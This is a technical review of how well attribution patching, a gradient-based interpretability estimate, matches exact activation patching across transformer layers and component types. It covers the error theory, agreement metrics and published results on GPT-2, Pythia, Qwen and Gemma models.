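# How attribution patching's accuracy varies by layer and component type

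## Activation patching, attribution patching and how their agreement is measured

Activation patching is a mechanistic interpretability method for finding which internal parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces a single internal activation with the value it takes on a contrasting prompt, and measures how much the output changes. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate this change for every part of the model at once. Researchers use it mainly because activation patching takes too much compute on large models.

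The estimate's accuracy depends on which type of component the researcher patches and how deep it is in the network, so this section describes the components first.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every layer adds its output. In GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model that is standard in patching experiments, the vector has 768 entries. Each of the model's twelve layers contains an attention sublayer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer.

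Attention layers move information between token positions. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 Small has twelve per layer, 144 in all. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. It takes the dot product of the query at one position with the key at that position and at each earlier one. A softmax function then turns these numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, mapped back to the width of the residual stream.

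An MLP layer, which has 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small, works on each position separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream, passes it through a curved activation function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. Before each attention or MLP layer, layer normalisation rescales the layer's input to a standard size. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

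Any of these quantities can serve as a component, but they differ in scope. Patching a neuron at one position changes a single number, while patching the residual stream at one position changes 768 numbers, which hold the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers have added there.

### Activation patching, step by step

Many of the comparisons between the two methods use indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, the essay that introduced the gradient method, uses this pair:

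- Clean prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", with the answer "Mary".
- Corrupted prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", with the answer "John".

The two prompts differ by one token, and everything else the model has to work out (the text is English, a name should come next, the name should be one of the two already mentioned) is the same. Patching from one run into the other therefore mainly affects the choice between the names. The output score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

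The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output score.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean value, and let all later layers recompute.
4. Subtract the score in step 2 from the score in step 3. The difference is the exact effect of that component.

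Steps 3 and 4 repeat for every component of interest. In symbols, let *a* be the component's activation in the run that receives the patch, δ its displacement (the stored value minus *a*), and *M* the output score as a function of this one activation. Then

exact effect = *M*(*a* + δ) − *M*(*a*).

When Nanda swept the residual stream of GPT-2 Small this way, the effect in the early layers was at the second mention of the subject, the only token that differs between the two prompts. Around layers 7 and 8 it moved to the final token, where the model makes its prediction, and hardly any of it passed through the positions in between. Researchers can use a sweep like this to find which layers and positions to study before they know what the heads in layers 7 and 8 compute.

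### Attribution patching, step by step

Attribution patching replaces step 3 with calculus. The researcher runs the model forward on the clean prompt and forward on the corrupted prompt, storing the activations both times, and then runs one backward pass from the output score of the corrupted run. A backward pass is the procedure that computes gradients during training. Here the researcher takes the gradient with respect to the activations instead of the model's weights. The gradient gives, for every entry of every activation, the rate at which the output score would change if that entry moved slightly and nothing else in its layer did. The estimate multiplies this rate by the distance the entry actually moves, then sums over entries:

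estimate = δ · ∇*M*(*a*).

Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.2 on the corrupted prompt and 1.2 on the clean one, and the gradient of the score at the corrupted activation is 0.5. Attribution patching estimates the effect as (1.2 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.5. If the score rises at the same rate all the way, the exact effect is also 0.5. If the score stops rising halfway, the exact effect is 0.25, so the estimate is twice the exact effect. The error comes entirely from changes in the gradient between the two activations.

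Attribution patching is linear, so its estimates can be added. The estimate for an attention layer's output equals the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head across the whole prompt equals the sum of its estimates at each position. Exact effects may not add up this way, because two patches made together can interact.

### What the two methods cost

Activation patching needs one forward pass per component, per position, per prompt pair. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to roughly four forward passes.

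In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 25 heads each, patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times the compute attribution patching needs. Patching every neuron can take far more forward passes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, and an exhaustive sweep would need a forward pass for each.

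Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair to activation patching, because researchers don't have to patch every small component. They can patch whole layers first, then split only the important layers into heads and only the important heads into positions. However, this works only if the coarse patches reveal where the important small components are.

Because attribution patching takes less compute than activation patching, Kramár and colleagues use it as a filter. They rank all components by the size of the estimate, then run activation patching down the list from the top. If a component's effect was overestimated, activation patching corrects the error with one extra forward pass. But an underestimated component may rank so low that nobody ever checks it. False negatives are therefore the more serious errors in this workflow, as Nanda also argues.

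### Which run supplies the gradient

The steps above patch clean activations into the corrupted run, which is called denoising, and take the gradient on the corrupted run. It is also possible to patch corrupted activations into the clean run, which is called noising, and take the gradient on the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour, while noising tests whether the component is necessary for it.

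Their example is a component C that depends on two earlier components, A and B. If C works only when both A and B carry the clean information, restoring A alone in the corrupted run does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks C. If either A or B is enough, restoring A has an effect and corrupting A has none. So even the exact effects, computed without approximation, depend on the direction of patching.

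The estimate can also change because the gradient comes from a different starting point. If the score is flat near the clean activation and steep near the corrupted one, a gradient from the clean run gives an estimate near zero and misses the effect, whereas a gradient from the corrupted run overestimates it. The same component would then look like a false negative in one study and a false positive in another.

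Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted run. Kramár and colleagues take it on the clean run, as do *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026). *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) is unclear on this, because its introduction describes a gradient at the corrupted activation but its table of notation defines the starting activation as the clean one. Kramár and colleagues expect denoising to give only "moderately different results", and they offer some preliminary evidence but no thorough test. The difference may well be small on the IOI pair above, since swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" gives another valid IOI pair, but other pairs lack this symmetry.

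### What each agreement measure picks up

There are several ways to score how well estimates agree with the exact effects for the same components, and these can give quite different results on the same data.

**Pearson correlation** measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely the points in a plot of estimates against exact effects fall along a straight line. It ignores the line's steepness and any constant offset, so estimates that are all half the true size have a correlation of 1. A few components with very large effects can almost entirely determine its value.

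**Slope** is the steepness of the best-fitting line, here with estimates on the vertical axis. A slope of 0.5 means that estimates rise half as fast as exact effects, a proportional error that Pearson correlation does not detect. Slope does not measure scatter around the line, and swapping the axes changes its value.

**Rank correlation** compares the order of components in the two lists and ignores the sizes of their effects. Spearman's version is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, and Kendall's counts how many pairs of components the two lists put in the same order. Every place in the ranking counts, so thousands of components with negligible effects can outweigh the few with large effects.

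**Relative error** divides the error by a measure of effect size, and authors choose different divisors. Zhang and Wang take the five components with the largest exact effects, average their absolute errors, and divide by the range of exact effects. Zhang and colleagues divide the summed absolute error over all components by the summed absolute exact effects. A 20% error under one definition therefore can't be compared with a 20% error under the other. The most obvious choice, dividing each component's error by its own exact effect, gives very large values for components whose effect is close to zero.

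**Top-k overlap** is the share of the k components with the largest exact effects that also appear among the k largest estimates. It suits the filtering workflow but does not measure agreement below the cut-off. Kramár and colleagues use a related measure, the number of forward passes needed to find all k components with the largest exact effects when testing components in order of estimated effect.

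**Sign agreement** is the share of components whose estimate has the same sign as the exact effect. It matters because some heads make the correct answer less likely, and an estimate with the wrong sign reverses the interpretation even if its size is right. The sign means little when an effect is near zero, so many irrelevant components can lower the share. Measures based on absolute values, such as the ranking that Kramár and colleagues use, don't account for sign.

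A made-up example with five components shows how much these can differ. The exact effects are 1.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2. One set of estimates halves every value. The other is exactly right except that it gives zero for the component whose effect is 0.4.

| Measure | Every estimate half the exact effect | One estimate zero, the rest exact |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.70 |
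| Slope | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Summed relative error | 50% | 21% |
| Top-2 overlap | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Sign agreement | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The halved estimates are much worse than the other set by relative error and slope, but they are flawless for listing which components to check. The other set would lead someone to overlook the second most important component, despite its Pearson correlation of 0.92.

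Pearson and Spearman correlations can also diverge on real data. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two patching methods on two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Both correlations are high for GR00T N1.7 (Pearson 0.946, Spearman 0.972) and close to zero for π0.5 (0.089 and 0.097). In a further comparison on π0.5, the Spearman correlation rose about 2.5-fold while the Pearson correlation barely changed, because the ordering of the layers had improved but the estimated sizes were still wrong.

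All of these measures also depend on which components are pooled, and pooling unlike components can make agreement look better or worse than it is for any one of them.

The main studies differ on nearly every choice described so far:

| Study | Gradient from | Output score | Components | Agreement measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | Corrupted run | Logit difference | Residual stream, layer outputs, heads and their parts | Scatter plots of values and ranks |
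| Kramár and colleagues | Clean run | Negative log-probability of the clean answer | Queries, keys, values, head outputs; neurons | Cost of finding the k largest effects |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Clean run | Logit difference | Residual stream, attention outputs, MLP outputs | Pearson correlation |
| Zhang and Wang | Described both ways | Log-probability of the correct token | Attention heads; MLP neurons or outputs | Top-5 relative error, top-k overlap, rank correlation |
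| Zhang and colleagues | Clean run | Logit difference | Attention heads; MLP neurons | Mean absolute and relative error, recall of the ten largest |

Averaging over many prompt pairs can introduce a subtler mismatch. Kramár and colleagues average a component's exact effects and then take the absolute value, but they take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, so that estimates of opposite sign don't cancel. A component that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half can therefore have a small average exact effect and a large average estimate, even if the gradient estimate is accurate for every prompt pair.

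### Why activation patching is the reference, and what it depends on

Papers in this literature all score attribution patching's estimate against activation patching, which Zhang and Wang call the "gold standard". They do so because activation patching makes the intervention and reruns the rest of the network, recomputing every softmax and normalisation step, so its result involves no approximation. But it measures only how one score changes, on one prompt pair, when one activation is changed.

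Patching results depend on the choice of prompt pair. Heimersheim and Nanda note, in their catalogue of IOI corruptions, that changing which name is the indirect object reveals components that track that name's identity and position, whereas replacing all the names reveals every component relevant to the task. Papers that use IOI also differ in their choice of corruption. Nanda swaps the two names, while the single IOI pair in Kramár and colleagues makes a third name, Ashley, the giver in the corrupted prompt, so no name repeats and the prompt is no longer an IOI problem.

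Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much these choices affect the results. They patched each attention head of GPT-2 Small on 500 IOI prompts, counting a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. They compared the detected heads with those that earlier, more laborious work had identified. With a name swap as the corruption, patching detected both "negative name movers", heads that push against the correct answer, when the effect was measured by logit difference, but only one when it was measured by the probability of the correct answer. Using random noise instead of a name swap also changed which heads were detected. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect in the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

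The choice of output score can also bias the comparison between the two patching methods. Kramár and colleagues note that the logit difference is linear in the final logits, which might favour attribution patching. They instead chose log-probability, which applies one more nonlinear function to the logits. This choice alone may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

Even the exact effect measured by activation patching can understate a component's importance. When an ablation disables certain heads, later heads partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution, leaving a visible effect of roughly 30%. An accurate attribution patching estimate would be just as small. Agreement between the two methods therefore shows that the gradient reproduces the intervention's effect, but not that it identifies every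 important component.

### Nanda's original claim

Nanda's essay was the first to describe where the approximation holds. The approximation is decent for "small" activations such as head outputs and bad for "big" ones such as the residual stream. The evidence is a set of scatter plots for the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. The estimates were poor for residual-stream positions and the first MLP layer, but good for all other layer outputs, head outputs, and the queries, keys, values and attention weights within heads.

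Whether a patch counts as small depends on its size relative to the rest of the residual stream, because layer normalisation rescales whatever enters a layer. A head output is usually a minor share of that stream, while a residual-stream patch replaces all of it.

Nanda presented this as an incomplete project with limited data, on one model and one task, and recommended using the method to generate hypotheses, then testing them with exact experiments. Kramár and colleagues repeated the warning about large components two years later but did not test it, because they restricted their experiments to heads and neurons. Nanda's results also included an exception to the size rule. All twelve MLP layers add one vector to the residual stream at each position, but the estimates failed only for the first. Nanda attributed this partly to size, since an early layer's output makes up a larger share of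 a stream that has little else in it yet. He also suspected that GPT-2 Small uses this layer as an extension of the token embedding, where the points on a straight line between two words may not be meaningful.

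## Why a gradient estimate misses the exact effect

Attribution patching measures the slope of the output score once, at the unpatched activation, and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the patched activation. In a transformer the slope usually changes along the way, and a Taylor expansion shows what determines the size of the resulting error.

### The error as a change in slope

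Imagine moving the activation gradually from *a* to *a* + δ instead of replacing it in one go, with *t* running from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. At each point the output score changes at some rate as *t* increases. The estimate is this rate at *t* = 0, while the exact effect is its average over the whole path. If the rate changes steadily, its average differs from its starting value by half of the total change. That half is the leading term of the error, which Zhang and Wang write as

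exact effect − estimate = ½ δᵀ*H*δ + Φ(δ).

*H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. The value in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the gradient for entry *i* of the activation changes as entry *j* changes. For the residual stream at one position of GPT-2 Small, the table is 768 by 768. Multiplying it by δ on both sides gives a single number, the total change in slope over this displacement implied by the starting curvature. Φ(δ) is the remainder, which is non-zero when *H* changes along the path.

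*H* depends on everything between the component and the output score. Researchers disagree about how much of the curvature comes from the component's own activation function and how much comes from later layers.

The exact effect is larger than the estimate when the slope rises along the path and smaller when it falls. Zhang and colleagues find that many components' errors on a single prompt share a sign, perhaps because their effects pass through the same curved functions downstream, although nothing in the formula requires this. The errors vary widely in size, and in a small GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

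### Length, curvature and slope

Let ‖δ‖ be the length of the displacement. Let *s* be the slope of the output score per unit of length in that direction, and *k* the curvature. Then

- estimate = *s*‖δ‖
- leading error = ½*k*‖δ‖²
- leading error relative to the estimate = *k*‖δ‖ / 2*s*.

Doubling the displacement doubles the estimate but quadruples the leading error term, so the relative error doubles. The estimate for a component can therefore be poor because the displacement is large, the output score curves strongly in that direction, or the slope at the starting point is shallow.

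Displacement length alone doesn't reliably predict accuracy across models, because their activations differ in scale. Zhang and Wang measured a median head displacement of 0.73 in GPT-2 Small and 4.81 in Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter Google model. Gemma's median displacement was more than six times as long, but its typical head estimate was only slightly less accurate.

The formula also qualifies the rule that large components have worse estimates, because size matters to the extent that a component's parts interact. If a component consists of ten equal parts, such as ten heads in one layer, its estimate is the sum of their estimates. Its second-order error contains ten terms for the parts themselves and ninety cross terms, one for each ordered pair of different parts. The whole has the same relative error as its parts if the cross terms are all zero, and ten times that error if every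 cross term equals a part's own term. Parts can interact through layer normalisation, which divides them all by the same number.

### A worked example and the reliability score

Zhang and Wang turn the relative error into a diagnostic, the reliability score:

reliability score = |δᵀ*H*δ| / (2 |estimate|).

Computing the score doesn't require the full table *H*, because a second backward pass gives the product *H*δ directly. A low score means the second-order term is small relative to the estimate. The score's name is slightly confusing, because a higher score means a less reliable estimate.

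In a simple example, a component has a single activation *a*, which starts at 0, and the output score is *M*(*a*) = *a* − 0.1*a*². The slope is 1 − 0.2*a*, which is 1 at the start, and the second derivative is −0.2 everywhere.

| | δ = 1 | δ = 5 | δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Exact effect | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Second-order term | −0.1 | −2.5 | −10 |
| Reliability score | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

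Since this function is quadratic, the remainder is zero and the second-order term is the whole error. The reliability score divides the error by the estimate, not by the exact effect, so a score of 0.5 here means the estimate is twice the exact effect. If the curvature had the opposite sign, the same score would mean the exact effect is one and a half times the estimate.

*M* peaks at *a* = 5 and returns to zero by *a* = 10, where the estimate is most misleading. Nanda describes something similar in GPT-2 Small's backup heads, which compensate for disabled heads. Their adjustments cancel out over the full patch but not partway through it. He considers the resulting overestimate partly an advantage because it draws attention to heads that would show no effect under activation patching.

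*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a twofold overestimate on real data. For edges, the connections between pairs of components, it fits a line to exact effects against estimates and finds a slope of 0.531. But the R² is only 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52. Scatter flattens an ordinary least-squares line, so with that correlation the slope would be 0.52 even if estimates and exact effects had the same overall spread. The result is therefore better evidence that edge estimates are noisy than that they are systematically twice too large.

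### The remainder, and when the expansion breaks down

To limit the remainder, Zhang and Wang assume that the output score is smooth along the patch. *M* must be twice continuously differentiable around the straight segment from *a* to *a* + δ, and there must be a constant *L*₃ such that *H* at the point *a* + *t*δ differs from *H* at *a* by at most *L*₃*t*‖δ‖. It follows that

|Φ(δ)| ≤ *L*₃‖δ‖³ / 6.

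At point *t*, the drift in *H* changes the curvature along the patch by at most *L*₃*t*‖δ‖³. This change affects the slope only over the remaining 1 − *t* of the path, so integrating *t*(1 − *t*) from 0 to 1 gives the factor of one sixth.

Softmax and the common activation functions GELU and SiLU are smooth enough for this, as is layer normalisation unless its input has almost no variance. ReLU, an older activation function, isn't smooth enough because it has a kink at zero.

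The bound also limits how far the reliability score can be from the true relative error. Let α be the largest possible remainder divided by the size of the second-order term. If α is below 1, the true relative error lies between (1 − α) and (1 + α) times the reliability score. However, α depends on *L*₃, which a researcher can't compute from the starting point alone. Zhang and Wang estimated *L*₃ by probing *H* at three points along each patch. The resulting bound held for 82% of head–prompt pairs in GPT-2 Small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, though it was usually loose in those cases. A bound using the true *L*₃ would hold for all pairs, but three probes in one direction can only underestimate *L*₃.

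The expansion stops being useful when the displacement is so large that the remainder is comparable to the second-order term. In attention, for example, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid when only one key changes, and this S-shaped curve is nearly flat at both ends. A simple case uses the attention weight itself as the output score and moves the sigmoid's input between −6, where the weight is 0.002, and 0, where it is 0.5.

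| | Input from −6 to 0 | Input from 0 to −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.015 | −1.5 |
| Exact effect | 0.498 | −0.498 |
| Second-order term | 0.044 | 0 |
| Reliability score | 3.0 | 0 |

When the attention weight rises, the estimate is about 34 times too small. The reliability score is high, which clearly indicates a bad estimate, but adding the second-order term still recovers only 12% of the exact effect. When the weight falls, the estimate is three times too large and implies an impossible change, since an attention weight of 0.5 can't fall by 1.5. Yet the reliability score is zero, because a sigmoid has no curvature at its midpoint. A low score therefore indicates a good estimate only if the remainder is also small, and in practice the score separates good estimates from bad ones only moderately well.

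Zhang and Wang found one task on which the expansion failed in a real model. On IOI in the open model Pythia-410M, the average error on the five most important heads was 22% of the range of exact effects. Adding the second-order term raised the error to 47%.

### How a shallow slope hides an important component

The upward move in the sigmoid example is a false negative. The quadratic example also produces one if the patch runs backwards, from *a* = 5 to *a* = 0. The slope at 5 is zero, so the estimate is zero, but the exact effect is −2.5. The reliability score is then undefined because its denominator is zero. Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite so that the component is still checked.

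A poor choice of output score can make the gradient estimate miss the effect of every component at once. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) gives the example of KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the unpatched model's. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum on the unpatched run. The gradient there is zero for every component, so all the estimates are zero too, however large the exact effects are.

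*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses log-probability, which doesn't have this problem. It still averages the gradient over the path between the two prompts instead of using a single gradient, because individual components can have near-zero gradients under any output score. Taking the gradient from the other end of the path isn't reliable either. For one IOI edge that *EAP-GP* (2025) examines, the gradient is close to zero over both the first and the last fifth of the path.

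Cancellation can make the gradient estimate much too small even when no function is saturated. Kramár and colleagues split a component's effect into a direct part, which reaches the output without passing through later layers, and an indirect part, which passes through them. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the exact effect.

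Three neurons in Pythia-12B had the false negatives that shrank most under a correction for cancellation. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, against a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect, which fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

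Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, which detects repeated tokens, is an example of a false negative. Over 50 IOI prompts, Zhang and Wang measured an exact effect of 0.765 for this head, which ranked it seventh of 144. Its gradient estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th. The reliability score of 1.32 was a clear warning, but it understated the error, which was 3.4 times the estimate. The second-order term accounted for 0.23 of the 0.59 difference, and the remainder accounted for the other 0.36.

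Someone who runs activation patching on only the ten components with the highest estimates would not test this head. Reaching it would take 27 exact measurements per prompt instead of seven, and the first ten results would give no reason to continue. A false positive among those ten would waste only one measurement. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues didn't assess how common false positives are, so their results don't measure how often attribution patching overestimates.

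This asymmetry exists only when researchers check the estimates against exact effects. If they publish the estimates, or average them over thousands of prompts, without checking any, overestimates go uncorrected too.

### What the formula predicts for each component type

The displacement and the first curved function that a patch meets are different for each component type. These give the following hypotheses:

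| Component | Displacement | First curved function after the patch | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head output | Small share of the residual stream | Next layer normalisation | Small |
| Value vector | Changes the head output proportionally | Next layer normalisation | Small, as for head outputs |
| Query or key | Can shift attention completely | The head's own softmax | Large where attention is saturated, otherwise small |
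| Neuron, before its activation function | One number | The activation function | Moderate to large |
| Neuron, after its activation function | One number | Next layer normalisation | Small |
| MLP layer output | Sum over thousands of neurons | Next layer normalisation | Larger than for single neurons after activation, worst in the first layer |
| Residual-stream position | The entire stream | Next layer normalisation | Largest |

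The two neuron rows are the clearest test because patching a neuron before or after its activation function has the same exact effect, so any difference in their error must come from the estimate. Kramár and colleagues chose to patch after the function because that makes the output score closer to linear in the activation.

The expected accuracy of the estimates for queries and keys depends most on the prompts. An attention weight that moves from 0.3 to 0.7 stays on the steep part of the softmax, but one that moves from near zero to near one starts and ends where the softmax is flat. A study could therefore find good estimates for queries and keys on one task and bad ones on another.

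Depth should matter as well, because a patch in an early layer passes through more curved functions on its way to the output, so the slope has more chances to change. Nanda likewise guessed that attribution patching works best towards the end of a model. But the expansion covers only one component on one prompt pair, and Zhang and Wang don't claim to prove how curvature builds up over layers, so the prediction about depth has the weakest theoretical support.

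## Measured agreement for attention, MLP and residual-stream patches

Two studies provide a first check on these predictions by measuring agreement separately for several component types within the same models. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues correlate estimates with exact effects on the IOI task, while Zhang and Wang measure the typical error on factual prompts. Both find that attention estimates are usually accurate and residual-stream estimates are clearly less accurate. Their MLP results are harder to compare because the first study patches whole layers and the second mostly patches single neurons.

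### Correlations on the IOI task

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made 100 pairs of IOI prompts from three sentence templates. The second prompt in each pair swaps only the giver and the recipient. The output score is the logit difference. For each patched vector, they computed the exact effect and an estimate, then took the Pearson correlation between the two sets of values for each component type.

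This study's "attention outputs" appear to be the outputs of whole attention layers. Zhang and Wang work with individual heads, and they left this study's method out of their comparison because its granularity was different.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.671 | 0.961 | 0.551 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
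| Pythia-70M | 0.728 | 0.981 | 0.507 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.695 | 0.879 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.684 | 0.933 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 |

Attention outputs have the highest correlation in six of the eight models, and in five of those six it is above 0.93. The exceptions are GPT-2 Large, where the correlation for attention is 0.461 and the residual stream has the highest, and Qwen2-7B, where all three correlations are low and the one for MLP outputs is slightly higher than the others.

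The second-ranked type depends on the model family. The residual stream ranks above MLP outputs in all five GPT-2 and Pythia models, by a wide margin in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large. MLP outputs rank higher in both Qwen2 models and in Gemma2-2B. These three are the only models in the study whose MLP layers use multiplicative gates, in which one set of activations scales another. That may be a coincidence, since the families also differ in training data and many other ways.

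Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't report confidence intervals, so small gaps in the table are weak evidence of a real difference. MLP outputs' lead of 0.033 over the residual stream in Qwen2-0.5B could easily be noise, but their lead of 0.519 in Gemma2-2B is much less likely to be.

The MLP column also varies the most, from 0.006 to 0.910. One badly estimated layer with large effects may make the score for all MLP outputs very low. In GPT-2 Small, that layer could be the first, the only one where Nanda found poor MLP estimates. Attribution patching could therefore still work in some of GPT-2 Large's MLP layers, despite the score of 0.006.

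### Relative errors on factual prompts

Zhang and Wang study three tasks, but their breakdown by component type mainly uses factual completion, in which the model predicts the next token of a factual statement. They corrupt each prompt by replacing one token near the beginning with a random token from the vocabulary, and they score the output by the log-probability of the correct next token.

The table gives their median relative errors before any correction. A record is one component on one prompt. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them.

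| Component | Model | Median relative error | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | GPT-2 Small | 5.1% (4.1–6.1) | 5,760 |
| Attention heads | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 20,993 |
| Attention heads | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 11,680 |
| Attention heads | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 19,749 |
| Neurons after the activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3% (3.7–4.9) | 2,943 |
| Neurons after the activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% (5.4–7.0) | 27,393 |
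| Neurons before the activation function | GPT-2 Small | 32.8% (28.4–37.2) | 4,320 |
| Neurons before the activation function | Pythia-410M | 35.2% (31.1–39.3) | 5,871 |
| Neurons before the activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% (31.6–39.2) | 27,393 |
| Residual stream | GPT-2 Small | 42.1% (36.8–47.4) | 240 |
| Residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4% (39.5–51.3) | 480 |
| MLP layer output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 980 |

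Errors are at most 7.4% for heads and for neurons after the activation function, and at least 32.8% for everything else. The order within the high-error group is less certain. In GPT-2 Small, the intervals for the residual stream and for neurons before the activation function overlap slightly. The only figure for whole MLP outputs comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the study has no residual-stream figure for that model to compare it with.

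The cleanest comparison in the table is for Pythia-2.8B, because its two neuron rows contain 27,393 records each. The median error is nearly six times as high before the activation function as after it, which matches the prediction for these two patches.

The number of records ranges from 240 to 27,393. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, so its 240 residual-stream records over 20 prompts amount to one patch per layer per prompt, and they can't show how the error varies between token positions. For Pythia-410M, the head figure uses 55 prompts and the neuron figures use 20, but this makes little difference. On a matched set of 20 prompts, the head error was 4.4%.

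How Zhang and Wang selected neurons is a bigger uncertainty. They say they sampled 256 per layer, which would give 61,440 records for GPT-2 Small on 20 prompts, but the table has 4,320 records and they don't explain the difference. If they dropped neurons with negligible effects, the median describes neurons that have larger effects than average.

### What the two measures show together

GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M are the only models for which both studies report attention and residual-stream results.

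| Model | Attention: correlation | Attention: median error | Residual stream: correlation | Residual stream: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.979 | 5.1% | 0.753 | 42.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 4.1% | 0.695 | 45.4% |

Attribution patching is most accurate for attention on both measures in both models. The studies used different tasks, corruptions and output scores, so attention's top ranking probably doesn't depend on one particular set-up. The residual-stream estimates might seem fairly good from their correlation of 0.753, but their relative error of 42.1% suggests that they are poor.

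The two figures are compatible because Pearson correlation ignores proportional errors. A fairly high correlation is also easy to achieve on IOI, because nearly all the large residual-stream effects in GPT-2 Small are at two token positions. Estimates that are large at those positions will correlate with the exact effects even when their sizes are wrong. The residual-stream correlations therefore suggest that attribution patching can roughly locate the important positions, but they don't justify relying on its estimates of effect size.

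*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports the residual-stream result. It says attribution patching does particularly poorly in the residual stream, and in its test on GPT-2 Small, removing layer normalisation did not improve the method's accuracy.

Estimates matched exact effects much more closely for smaller pieces of the same residual stream. Zhang and Wang split it using a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents each residual-stream vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large set. They patched about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 Small on IOI prompts. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.9999 in layer 5 and 0.9996 in layer 9, compared with 0.753 for whole residual-stream vectors in the other study. The two experiments may have used different output scores, and Zhang and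 Wang tested only two layers, but the result fits Nanda's rule that estimates are better for small patches.

The low median errors for heads need more caution than the correlations do. A typical head has little influence on any one task, so a median over all heads mostly describes heads that researchers would not study. On factual prompts in Pythia-410M, the median head error is 4.1%, but the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects is 68.7% of the range of exact effects. The two figures define error differently, which makes the contrast more striking. Many heads have effects near zero, so the range is at least about as large as any single effect, and dividing by it tends to make an error look smaller.

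On IOI, the errors on the five most important heads are between 15% and 22% across the five models tested, which fits the high attention correlations better. Attention estimates therefore seem considerably more trustworthy on IOI than on factual completion. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested agreement by component type only on IOI, so their attention column may overstate agreement on other tasks.

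### How much the corruption and output score matter

Swapping a name leaves the sentence natural, but a random token usually makes no sense in its context and may disturb many of the model's computations. Zhang and Wang tested how much the choice matters for attention heads. They used random tokens in one version, took replacement activations from unrelated prompts in another, and set the activations to zero in a third.

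| Model and prompts | Random token | Activation from another prompt | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, first check | 7.4% | 16.1% | 18.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | not reported | 17.0% | 19.2% |
| Pythia-1B | 42.6% | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | not reported | 4.9% | 13.2% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | not reported | 13.3% | 9.4% |

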